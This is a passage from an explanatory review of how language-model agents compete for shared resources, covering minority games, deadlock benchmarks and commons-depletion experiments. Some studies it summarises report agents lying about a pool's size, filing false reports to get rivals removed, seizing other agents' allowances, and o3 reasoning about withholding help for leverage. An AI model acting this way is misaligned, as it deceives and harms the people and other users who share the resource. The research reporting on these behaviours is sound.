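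The incentives roughly predict this result for agents told to put quality first. They explain it less well for agents told mainly to avoid the penalty. Five agents with that instruction could all have followed it by asking for 4 units each, so their failure looks more like poor coordination. The experiment is small, but it suggests that changing the prompt can remove a bad incentive and still leave agents unable to agree on who should cut back.

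### Predictions that defeat themselves

In the server experiment, asking for more was always the better choice for an individual agent, but often the best choice depends on what everyone else does. The economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known example in 1994, inspired by El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people decide separately each week whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. Any definite forecast that they all share and act on is wrong, because they all go if they predict a quiet night and all stay home if they predict a crowd.

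Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into the *minority game* in 1997. An odd number of agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. A method for predicting the winning side loses its value once most agents use it.

These games have equilibria, but identical agents can't work out what to do from the equilibria alone. Suppose seven agents want a resource that can serve two per round but serves nobody if more than two try. It would be stable for any two to try while the other five hold back. There are 21 such pairs, and agents that reason the same way from the same information have no basis for choosing one.

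They could randomise instead. If each agent tries with probability 2/7, independently of the rest, the average number of attempts is exactly two. The chance that more than two agents try is

1 − (5/7)⁷ − 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ − 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.32.

The resource is overloaded in about 32% of rounds, exactly full in another 32%, and underused in the remaining 36%. On average it serves 0.90 agents per round, compared with the two that a rota would serve. Independent, identical agents do best with a slightly lower probability of about 0.24, which raises the average only to 0.94. Scarcity alone would leave five agents unserved in each round, and the lack of coordination leaves about one more unserved on average.

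Correlated choices make the problem worse. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the general formula. If *N* agents each try with probability *p*, and any two agents' choices have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number of attempts is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With seven agents, a correlation of just 0.2 more than doubles the variance of demand. Average demand doesn't change, but more rounds are very crowded or nearly empty. The next table shows the effect of correlation when each of the seven agents still tries in 2/7 of rounds. In the middle row, there are two groups of three whose members always act together, and the seventh agent acts alone.

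| How the agents choose | Rounds overloaded | Average number served | Average excess over capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 32% | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Two groups of three, one alone | 49% | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| All seven together | 29% | 0 | 1.43 |

Mori and Johnson argue that correlation raises the probability of overload. It does in the middle row, because a group of three is just large enough to overload the resource by itself. In the last row, overloads are slightly rarer than with independent choices, but each one involves seven agents, and no one is ever served. The frequency of overload alone can therefore be a misleading measure of harm.

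### Copies of the same model

Agents built on the same language model are likely to make correlated choices, since they often get similar prompts and process them in the same way. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), researchers paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself and rewarded the pair for choosing differently. The copies still chose the same option 27% of the time, compared with 4% for humans, according to a later summary in *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026). *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies that knew they were playing against copies. In two-player games, they usually beat the equilibrium score when they had to choose the same option, but several open-weight models fell below it when they had to choose differently. Larger models weren't consistently better.

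Chong and colleagues examined whether a stronger model remains an advantage as more competitors adopt it. They ran a minority game with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Agents saw the last three winning sides and their own recent results, and scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In their simplest model, each weak agent leans towards a predictable side with probability ½ + *ε*, and each strong agent takes the opposite side with probability *q*. The strong agents' advantage disappears when their share of the population reaches

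*f*\* = 2*ε* / (2*ε* + 2*q* − 1).

Above this share, the strong agents themselves make up the crowd. Estimates from the games put *ε* at 0.039 and *q* at 0.737, which gives a threshold of 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11.

A lone strong agent scored 0.11 more per round than the weak ones, though with so few runs this could be chance. With two or three strong agents the advantage was gone, and with six, the strong agents scored 0.33 less than the weak ones. When all the agents were strong, they lost an average of 0.40 per round, compared with 0.26 when all were weak. At most five of 11 agents can win a round, so agents would lose an average of 0.09 even with perfect coordination, and 0.25 if they tossed fair coins. The weak agents therefore did about as well as they would have by tossing coins. The strong agents lost 0.15 more than that because their choices were correlated, and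 neither scarcity nor the scoring made this extra loss unavoidable.

Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number to use as it liked. This reduced the correlation between strong agents in two of three settings but didn't restore their advantage. Most agents mentioned the number but didn't follow it consistently. The experiment used one pair of models, one prompt and at most three runs per setting. The authors also point out that any shared habit would produce the reversal, whether or not the stronger model had learned to read the crowd.

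*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls the same difficulty the symmetry trap. In its main test, two agents must clear eight targets within ten steps without communicating. In the competitive version, a target counts only if exactly one agent chooses it. Two agents that draw from the same probability distribution over eight targets will collide with probability at least 1/8. Even if they adjust the distribution perfectly as targets disappear, their chance of clearing all eight in four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. This limit applies to every model and every level of randomness, so a more capable model can't overcome it unless the agents differ in some way.

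When the researchers labeled one agent the leader and the other the follower, and turned off the model's randomness, the pair never finished a competitive episode. The labels didn't determine which agent should take which target, so both agents chose the same one, collided, and revised their choices in the same way. Asking each agent to predict the other's choice helped somewhat, although the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. When an agent predicts what a copy of itself will choose and avoids that choice, the copy will often do the same.

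Yuan and colleagues instead instruct each agent to work out what the scene requires, put the targets in some natural order, and take the part that matches its label. If both agents list the balls from left to right, the leader can start at one end and the follower at the other. In the competitive version, agents that only reasoned about the next step succeeded 40.7% of the time, those that predicted each other 72.7%, and those using the new method 99.3%. When both agents had to choose the same target, the three rates were 96.7%, 86.7% and 100%. Copies of a model tend to arrive at the same division of labour, so the similarity that causes collisions is useful here.

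But these agents were a team, and it didn't matter which agent took which ball. If the targets were two cheap time slots and five expensive ones, an agent whose label matched an expensive slot might understand the division and still have a reason to ignore it. The main tests also used only one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

### Johnson's five levels of sophistication

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) claims more broadly that whether sophisticated agents help or harm a group depends on the ratio of capacity to population. The experiment uses seven small language models from the older GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, each with 124 to 410 million parameters. They compete for a resource that can serve between one and six of them.

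The models do not read any instructions. In each round, a model receives a string of digits showing how many agents tried in recent rounds and assigns probabilities to the next digit. A separate program, which knows the capacity *C*, adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to *C*. The result, *P*, is the model's implied probability that there will be room. Each agent also has a *disposition*, a number *d* between 0 and 1, and it tries to use the resource with probability

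*dP* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *P*).

An agent with *d* = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with *d* = 0 does the opposite. An agent scores +1 if it tries for the resource when there is room or holds back when there is an overload, and −1 otherwise.

Johnson compares five levels:

1. Identical agents that each try independently with probability *C*/7.
2. Identical models whose dispositions change in response to their scores.
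3. Different models with fixed dispositions.
4. Different models with dispositions that change.
5. The same as level 4, plus a rule that sorts agents into groups with similar dispositions.

Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels mathematically and ran the other three for 500 rounds, 20 times at each capacity. With a capacity of one, two or three, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. With four or more, levels 4 and 5 had the fewest, and almost none when the resource was plentiful. The ranking changed when capacity was about half the population, and Johnson found the same pattern with 11 and 15 agents.

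The effect of groups also reversed as capacity increased. Agents at level 5 usually formed two opposing groups of three and left one agent alone. This limited overloads when the resource was scarce, because it kept all seven from rushing in together, but it made demand swing unnecessarily when the resource was plentiful. With 15 agents, adding groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity ratio of 0.40 and raised them by 8.9 points at 0.67. This is the study's best-controlled comparison, because levels 4 and 5 used the same random seeds.

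At a capacity of one, the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Holding back during an overload counts as a win. Johnson interprets the result as some individuals profiting while the system fails, but no agent can use the resource successfully in more than the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so at least about 90% of those wins came from staying away. The most agents win when two try to use the resource and the other five hold back, an outcome that a principal whose agent needed the resource would not regard as a success.

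The crossover also has a simpler explanation. Level 1 aims to fill the resource exactly, so it overloads in roughly 26% to 36% of rounds whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stayed around three or four agents when the resource was plentiful, instead of rising with capacity. Seven agents flipping fair coins would behave in much the same way, overloading the resource in 94% of rounds at a capacity of one, 50% at three, 23% at four and 6% at five. Their overload rate falls below level 1's between three and four, close to half the population. Since coin flips involve no models, learning or groups, the crossover is weak evidence that intelligence was the cause.

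Level 1 is also given the ratio of capacity to population, an advantage that real agents may lack. The other agents never see either number, though an operator who knows the ratio could give it to sophisticated agents too. The dispositions and the grouping rule come from outside the language models, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form similar groups on their own. Johnson defends the small models as realistic for devices that must run a model locally, such as cars and medical monitors, but these models can't follow a rule or explain a choice as current agents can.

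Mori and Johnson ran the companion test on larger commercial models, with three or four agents that knew the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and a capacity of two, a group of larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Both groups did worse than agents choosing at random, which would overload it in 31.25% of rounds if each tried to use it with probability ½.

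The comparison between large and small models is less reliable, because the 43 runs also varied in how the researchers added randomness and in the agents' assigned personalities, which had a large effect. With three large-model agents and a capacity of one, cautious agents caused overloads in 25% of rounds, agents told to do the opposite of the crowd in 70%, and optimists in 89%. The results also appear inconsistent. With four agents and a capacity of two, an overload requires at least three attempts, so the headline overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 large-model agents from its four-agent runs in a category whose members average 21%. The two figures can't both be right if they come from the same runs.

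### Deadlock

Agents can also block each other when there is enough for all of them. Suppose A has locked a file and needs a GPU to continue, while B has the GPU and needs the file. If each keeps what it has until it gets the other, both will wait forever. Either could have finished first and then released everything to the other. This is *deadlock*, which requires four conditions that Edward Coffman and colleagues set out in 1971:

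- *Mutual exclusion*: only one agent at a time can use each resource.
- *Hold and wait*: agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- *No preemption*: no one can take a resource from an agent that holds it.
- *Circular wait*: there is a ring of agents in which each waits for something that the next one holds.

Removing any one of the four conditions makes deadlock impossible. For example, a rule that agents must request all the resources they need at once removes the hold-and-wait condition, though resources may then sit idle for longer.

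The standard illustration of deadlock is the *dining philosophers*, based on a problem posed by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. Two can eat at once, so all five could eat within three turns. But if they all pick up the fork on their left at the same time, every fork is taken and nobody can eat. Putting the forks down doesn't help if they all do it together and then reach left again.

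One solution is to number the forks and require each philosopher to pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Whoever holds the highest-numbered fork in use either has both forks already or is waiting for one with a higher number, which must be free. Either way, that philosopher can proceed, so a ring of waiting philosophers cannot form.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five language models released in 2025 on the dining philosophers problem. At each of up to 30 steps, an agent could take its left or right fork, release its forks, or wait. When five agents acted simultaneously and could not communicate, the deadlock rate was 25% for GPT-5.2, 55% for Claude Opus 4.5, 70% for Grok 4.1, 77% for Llama 4 Maverick and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose actions at random reached deadlock in 13% of episodes, but the samples are too small to show clearly that they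 did better than GPT-5.2.

These rates may overstate how often the agents were permanently stuck. The benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could still release one. It also counts episodes that run out of time as deadlocks. When the agents took turns to act, four of the six types of agent had no deadlocks, but Claude Opus 4.5 had them in 60% of episodes, mainly because its agents kept waiting until time ran out.

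The researchers then tested remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest deadlock rate. One round of messages before each action barely reduced the rate, to 87%. Three rounds reduced it to zero, presumably because the agents had time to notice and revise clashing plans, but required four to five times as many calls to the model. Letting the agents remember earlier steps made no detectable difference. With ten philosophers instead of five, the rate fell to 10%, since ten are less likely to take all the forks without anyone getting a pair.

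Adding one paragraph to the prompt prevented deadlock as effectively as the three rounds of messages. Deadlock disappeared when the paragraph told odd-numbered agents to reach left first and even-numbered ones to reach right first, and also when it told agents to sometimes wait a turn or two at random. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules around the agents, not the model's ability, determine the outcome. Their results for Gemini support the claim about rules, but the five models' deadlock rates still ranged from 25% to 90% under identical rules. Both prompts eliminated deadlock, but the group ate an average of 0.73 meals per step with the left-right rule and 0.28 with random waiting.

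## Depleting a shared resource that renews itself

The supply of fish, unlike a server's capacity, depends on how many were left to breed. A resource like this has a *stock*, the amount that exists at a given time, and a *flow*, the amount the stock grows in a given period. Agents can take the flow indefinitely, but taking more than that reduces the stock and usually later flows as well.

### Regrowth and the largest sustainable catch

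Much of the research on language-model agents uses a fishery from GovSim. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this simulation to test whether agents can look after a shared resource. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit.

If each agent catches ten tons, 50 remain and double to 100, and the agents can repeat this forever. If each catches fifteen, only 25 tons remain, which double to 50. In the second month the agents want 75 tons from a lake that holds 50, so they empty it. Each has then caught 25 tons in total, compared with 120 in a year at ten tons a month.

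A much smaller excess has the same result a little later. At eleven tons each, the lake holds 90 tons at the start of the second month, 70 at the start of the third and 30 at the start of the fourth, when the agents catch all the remaining fish. The excess is only five tons a month, but the missing fish would also have bred, so the shortfall more than doubles each month.

The most that agents can take period after period is the *maximum sustainable yield*, here 50 tons a month. Biologists usually assume a smoother pattern called logistic growth, in which a stock *S* grows by

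*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

per period, where *K* is the most the environment can hold and *r* is the growth rate. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed, and slow again when the lake is nearly full. It peaks at *S* = *K*/2, where it equals *rK*/4. Below that point, every fish removed also lowers the next period's growth, so a constant catch that was slightly too large at first becomes more excessive each time.

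### Open access, single ownership and patience

If one agent takes an eleventh ton while the other four keep to ten, 49 tons remain and grow to 98. The group then has to catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50 to leave 50 in the lake again. If the agents share this cut equally, the one that took the extra ton gains 1 ton and loses 0.4, while the others lose 1.6 between them. A single owner of the whole lake would gain 1 ton and lose 2, and so would not take the extra ton.

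The ecologist Garrett Hardin named this problem the *tragedy of the commons* in 1968. In his example, each herder on a common pasture keeps adding animals, because the herder gets all the profit from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. The economist H. Scott Gordon had concluded in 1954 that under *open access*, where nobody owns or regulates a fishery, competition among users destroys the surplus it could have produced.

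Even a single owner conserves the stock only if future catches matter enough. Economists represent how much they matter with a *discount factor*, *γ*, between 0 and 1. A ton next month is worth *γ* tons today, a ton in two months is worth *γ*², and so on. Catching 50 tons every month forever, starting today, is therefore worth 50/(1 − *γ*) tons today. If *γ* is below ½, this is less than the 100 tons the owner could get by taking the whole stock now.

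When several agents share the lake, patience can support restraint if they expect to go on fishing indefinitely and can see each other's catches. Suppose *n* agents each take an equal share of the 50 tons until somebody takes more, after which they all grab as much as they can. An agent that keeps to its share gets 50/*n* tons a month. One that doesn't can take everything the others leave, 50 + 50/*n* tons, but only once. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if

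(50/*n*)/(1 − *γ*) ≥ 50 + 50/*n*, which simplifies to *γ* ≥ *n*/(*n* + 1).

The threshold is about 0.83 for five agents and 0.995 for 200. Self-interested agents can conserve the resource, but this is harder in a large group.

No matter how patient the agents are, immediate depletion is also an equilibrium, because an agent that holds back saves nothing if all the others are about to take whatever they can. Knowing which month is last also leads self-interested agents to deplete the lake at once. Nobody has a reason to leave fish behind in that month. In the month before, a ton left in the lake would become two, but the agent that left it would expect only a fifth of them, or 0.4 tons, so it does better to take the ton. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

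### Agents that learn by trial and error

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when agents learn from experience how to harvest. Their agents collected apples in a simple video game and adjusted their behaviour to collect more. Apples regrew faster when more apples were nearby, and a patch stripped bare did not recover until the game restarted. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

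A lone agent learned to harvest apples sustainably and nearly optimally. Agents in a group wandered more or less at random for about the first 900 games, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they learned to harvest efficiently and stripped the map of apples. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per game as they had when acting at random. Each agent was getting better at its own task, so this is strong evidence that incentives alone can ruin a commons.

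Harvests recovered after about 1,500 games because the agents learned to use the beam on each other, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment and gave the apples time to regrow. When the researchers gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, it took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, in effect as the sole owner. Inequality was higher on maps where agents could more easily shut each other out.

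### Early results with language models

The GovSim experiments tested models that are now old. Five copies of a model shared a fishery. Each month they chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked. Other versions used a pasture or a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all twelve months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most of the models did not in any run.

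Four of the more successful models overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't communicate. Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory to tell it that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a certain amount. This extended survival by an average of four months. The sentence was meant to prompt *universalization*, moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everybody did the same.

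But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit as a number, which many of them could not work out themselves. When asked to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best model chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. The improvement may therefore come as much from being given the number as from ethical reasoning. Either way, the payoffs were the same with and without the sentence, so something other than incentives had been holding the agents back.

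### A shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) examined this more directly by comparing language models with calculated benchmarks for self-interested behaviour. Four agents run households that produce electricity by day and need it at night. Each needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night but has a daytime surplus of only 7.25 kWh, so each is 2.75 kWh short and the group is 11 kWh short. Each agent can switch off up to 3 kWh of its night-time demand.

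The agents can cover the gap from a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, where it renews fastest. In each round, an agent decides how much of its surplus to store, how much to contribute to the reserve, how much to request from it, and how much demand to switch off. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, every agent gets the same fraction of its request, and the public grid supplies the rest at a high price. Draining the reserve heavily also reduces its capacity.

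Each agent was told to maintain its own electricity supply for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included an explanation that heavy use would lower future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had contributed or taken, and they didn't know that a run lasted 24 rounds. Each group consisted of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, with ten runs per model in each condition.

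The researchers kept the group's demand fixed at 11 kWh and changed how quickly the reserve renewed. The important quantity is the ratio of this demand to the reserve's peak renewal. They measured depletion by the *reserve gap*, the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of the level where it renews fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

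| Demand ÷ peak renewal | Peak renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Self-interested benchmark, *γ* = 0.90 | Self-interested benchmark, *γ* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |

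All three models preserved the reserve when renewal could keep up with demand and depleted it otherwise. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve was almost empty by the end of 29 of 30 runs. The GPT agents' requests over the first twelve rounds averaged only 4% more than peak renewal, yet their reserve emptied in all ten runs, usually around round 20. The reserve started exactly at its most productive level, so every kWh of overuse slowed its renewal.

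Modest restraint would have kept the reserve from running out. At the same ratio, demand exceeded peak renewal by 1.83 kWh a night. Allowing for some wear on the reserve, each agent needed to switch off about half a kWh of the 3 kWh it could spare. Once the reserve was empty and stopped renewing, the group had to do without the full 11 kWh every night or buy it from the grid. In these runs, the groups bought 93% to 99% of their grid electricity in the second half.

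To test whether self-interest explained the depletion, the researchers looked for an approximate Nash equilibrium among four simulated users, each maximising only the value of its own supply. These users counted a kWh bought from the grid as twice as bad as one switched off, and gave later rounds less weight according to a discount factor *γ*. With *γ* = 0.95, the self-interested users kept the reserve at or above its most productive level in every condition, as did a single planner acting for all four.

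With *γ* = 0.90, they depleted the resource about as badly as Grok did. The small difference between 0.95 and 0.90 compounds, so a kWh ten rounds ahead has 60% of its present weight at 0.95 but only 35% at 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that self-interest alone did not cause the tragedy, and that the agents behaved like impatient optimisers.

### Bad incentives or short-sighted choices?

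The benchmark shows that these agents could keep the reserve while acting in their own interest, but not that self-interested agents would always find a way to do so. In the fishery, restraint and a rush by everyone to grab fish can both be equilibria at the same discount factor, and the energy calculation reports only one approximate equilibrium for each setting. That calculation also covers only users that contribute, request and switch off fixed fractions, and it assumes infinitely many rounds, whereas the experiment stopped after 24.

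The last difference matters for judging how foolish the agents were. Switching off about 2 kWh a night would have meant giving up about 50 kWh over 24 rounds. A GPT group whose reserve ran out in round 20 went without a similar amount of reserve energy in the remaining rounds, so much of the harm would have come after the experiment ended. Grok's reserve typically ran out around round 14, and its losses were about twice as large. Depletion was still a poor gamble because the agents didn't know when the run would end.

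Another test gives reason to doubt that impatience is the right description. The researchers made the reserve renew faster and raised demand to keep the ratio at 1.2. The gaps rose to 0.63 for GPT and Gemini and 0.72 for Grok, but the benchmark with *γ* = 0.90 had a gap of only 0.19. An agent with a stable preference for the present should resemble the same benchmark in both tests. The results fit better with a poor grasp of how the reserve renews or a failure to coordinate, two explanations that the researchers also leave open.

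Other experiments support the view that much of the damage comes from how current agents reason. Yuan and colleagues tested their method for dividing work among identical agents on GovSim without communication. The total catch was 400, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict one another, although both groups had the same information and payoffs.

Even a description of the agents' relationships can affect the results. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents that they liked, trusted or deferred to each other, or the reverse. Friendly descriptions led to clearly better results than hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons among groups of three. But compared with no description, friendly ones improved results for some models and worsened them for others, so adding one is not a dependable remedy.

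Changing the decision rule can have a larger effect. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, trained agents to choose the action they would want every agent to take. Each agent learns only from rounds in which everyone happened to act alike, so it never learns what it could gain by taking more than the rest. In a GovSim fishery with up to 200 agents, these agents sustained the stock and caught equal amounts, while the standard learning methods did worse.

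In the simple fishery above, an agent that reasons this way compares everyone taking a fair share with everyone grabbing. It prefers the fair share whenever *γ* is at least ½, however many agents there are, so the temptation to grab no longer grows with the size of the group. But as Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that doesn't reason this way can still exploit those that do.

The evidence suggests that short-sighted choices explain much of the depletion by today's language models, at least in small groups that will share the resource for a long time. But the problem may not disappear as agents improve. Perolat and colleagues' apple harvesters depleted the commons because they had become good at pursuing their own rewards.

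### Hardin and Ostrom

Hardin thought that people who were free to use a commons would ruin it, and that the remedy was private ownership or coercion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had avoided ruin by governing the resource themselves, and published them in *Governing the Commons* in 1990. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine.

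Ostrom found that long-lived arrangements usually included monitoring and *graduated sanctions*, penalties that start small and increase with repeated or serious offences. Her findings conflict with Hardin's argument less than they appear to, because his herders have no way to make or enforce rules. Hardin later conceded that his argument was about an unmanaged commons. Ostrom's cases show that self-government is possible, but not that it will emerge wherever it is needed.

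In the fishery, an agent that takes an eleventh ton gains a net 0.6 tons, so a fine worth slightly more than that deters it if detection is certain. If the other agents catch only one offence in four, the fine has to exceed 2.4 tons. A light first penalty avoids ruining an agent that made an honest mistake, which is useful when agents often miscalculate.

Enforcement is also a commons problem, because everyone benefits from the restraint it produces but only those who monitor and punish do the work. Each user would therefore prefer to leave it to somebody else, though Törbel's official had a personal reason to do it.

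### Rules that agents make for themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write the laws of their own fishery. Five agents share a lake under the same doubling rule as in GovSim, but each needs seven tons a round to stay in the game and can use savings to cover a shortfall. After each harvest, agents can discuss and propose laws, written as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, fine agents, move resources between accounts or remove a member. The software tests each proposal and previews its effects for the agents, who can adopt it by majority vote.

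Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, under three levels of supply. The agents need a total of 35 tons a round. In the abundant version, the lake can sustain a catch of 50 tons. In the second version, its capacity declines until it can sustain only 32.5 tons, but the early surplus can cover the later shortage. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch drops to 28 tons, enough for exactly four agents.

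Under abundance, 30 of 40 runs (75%) with lawmaking lasted all twelve rounds without an agent starving, compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) without it. The result is promising but uncertain, since the p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.21 after correction for the study's six comparisons. In the second version, the rate was 5% with or without lawmaking. In the harshest version, it was 2.5% with lawmaking and zero without, a difference of one run.

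Scarcity explains only part of this failure. The lake could feed four of the five agents, so losing one was hard to avoid, but on average fewer than one remained at the end. The groups overfished, failed to remove anyone in time, or both.

Across the three versions, about one in six proposals would have removed an agent named in the preview. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposals to cap catches. Rehm then took one removal law and varied when it would take effect. Models approved it 8% of the time when it would remove an agent at once and the preview named that agent, and 55% of the time when removal would come only in a later crisis and the preview showed nobody affected. Most of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

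Three changes to the harshest version help to separate the causes:

- When the models could reason at greater length before proposing and voting, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successful groups had removed members.
- When one agent could pass laws without a vote, the rate was 15%, which is not clearly different from the baseline.
- When the group started with a treasury of 100 tons, the rate was again 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

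The treasury was large enough to cover the worst annual shortfall of 84 tons (seven tons a round for twelve rounds). But agents had to pass a law to distribute it, and 29 of the 40 groups still failed, so a shortage of fish alone does not explain those failures.

### Monitoring and punishment among agents

Agents that can punish each other don't always do so. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a public-goods game, in which each agent decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Agents could join an institution that let them pay to punish others. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), models trained for extended reasoning more often opted out of punishment and *free-rode*, benefiting from the fund without contributing their share. This lowered both their own payoffs and the group's. The game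 has no stock to deplete, but agents face the same temptation to leave enforcement to others.

Sanctions also give agents a new way to compete. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other for breaking rules in a fishery, on a social network and in a market for chatbots. The researchers made half the agents in each group behave badly, either by prompting them to win at all costs or by training them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice. In the simplest system, a single report permanently removed the accused agent.

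The agents trained on harmful material often filed false reports on the social network and in the chatbot market, where the removal of any competitor helped them. In both settings, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. In the fishery, these agents trained on harmful material mostly reported real offenders, apparently because overfishing by others reduced their own future catch. A renewable resource can give even a badly behaved agent a reason to enforce the rules. This didn't hold for agents with the win-at-all-costs prompts, which filed far more false reports in the fishery.

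Ye and Steinhardt then designed systems that tracked the reliability of each agent's reports and penalised repeated false reports increasingly heavily, a form of graduated sanction applied to the accusers. The best design removed half as many good agents as the simplest did, at the same rate of removing bad ones.

### Unequal power

Most of these experiments give every agent the same rights. Borah compared groups of four equals with groups in which one agent had more power. The agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. Each agent earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool that round. A "boss" has the same limit on how much it can take as the others but chooses after seeing what they took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains.

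A king has little to gain from taking everything left in the pool. If all four agents each take $15, the pool recovers fully and each earns $20 a round, or $240 over the game's twelve rounds. A king that instead takes the $75 left by the other three earns $25 that round and ends the game.

Many kings still depleted the resource. Groups of GPT-5 agents survived every game among equals and every game with a boss, but none with a king. GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of 96% of what remained, and their games ended after about one round, even though the model had answered every question correctly on a separate test of choosing sustainable amounts.

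Across eleven models, the survival rate was 73% lower with a king than among equals, but GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash groups survived all their games with a king. In the surviving GPT-4o and o3 games that Borah shows in detail, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, which is roughly what a patient, self-interested agent with a known deadline would do. When kings could also lie to the others about the size of the pool, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 60%. Each model had only five runs in each version, so differences between individual models are tentative.

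### Newer and stronger models

In 2024, more capable models were clearly better at preserving GovSim's resources. Later results are less consistent. Five of the six models in Borah's main comparison survived every game among equals. However, that game rewards agents for what they leave in the pool, which makes restraint easier. The three models in the energy experiment, all from 2026, failed as soon as demand exceeded renewal.

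More reasoning helps in some settings. It helped Rehm's lawmakers. In the energy experiment, it cut Gemini's reserve gap from 0.455 to 0.102 at a ratio of 1.2, while GPT and Grok didn't improve. An agent that thinks longer may work out how the reserve renews, but it may also notice that it can profit from others' restraint.

Models can also fail for different reasons. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which an agent could help another without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 often wrote in its private reasoning about withholding help to gain leverage, while GPT-4.1-mini rarely did so and performed poorly because it lacked competence. Clearer instructions might be enough for GPT-4.1-mini, but o3 may need a different incentive.

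The company that trained a model may predict how it will treat a shared resource better than the model's size or age does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The model's provider explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability. These games don't involve a renewable resource, so they are only indirect evidence of how models would treat one.

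GPT-5.6 appears only in an informal test by a pseudonymous blogger, snats, in *The agents, they just want to talk*. Five agents each had a limited allowance of text to produce, could claim more from a common pool, and were told to last as long as possible. The first agents to notice the pool raced to claim it, and later the group began exchanging notes and trying to collaborate. The pool refilled on a timer regardless of how much the agents took, so racing for it didn't reduce future supply. In a second run, the agents discovered that they could also take from each other's allowances, and one took 1,750 units from another that had started with 2,000.

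## Taking a resource that another already holds

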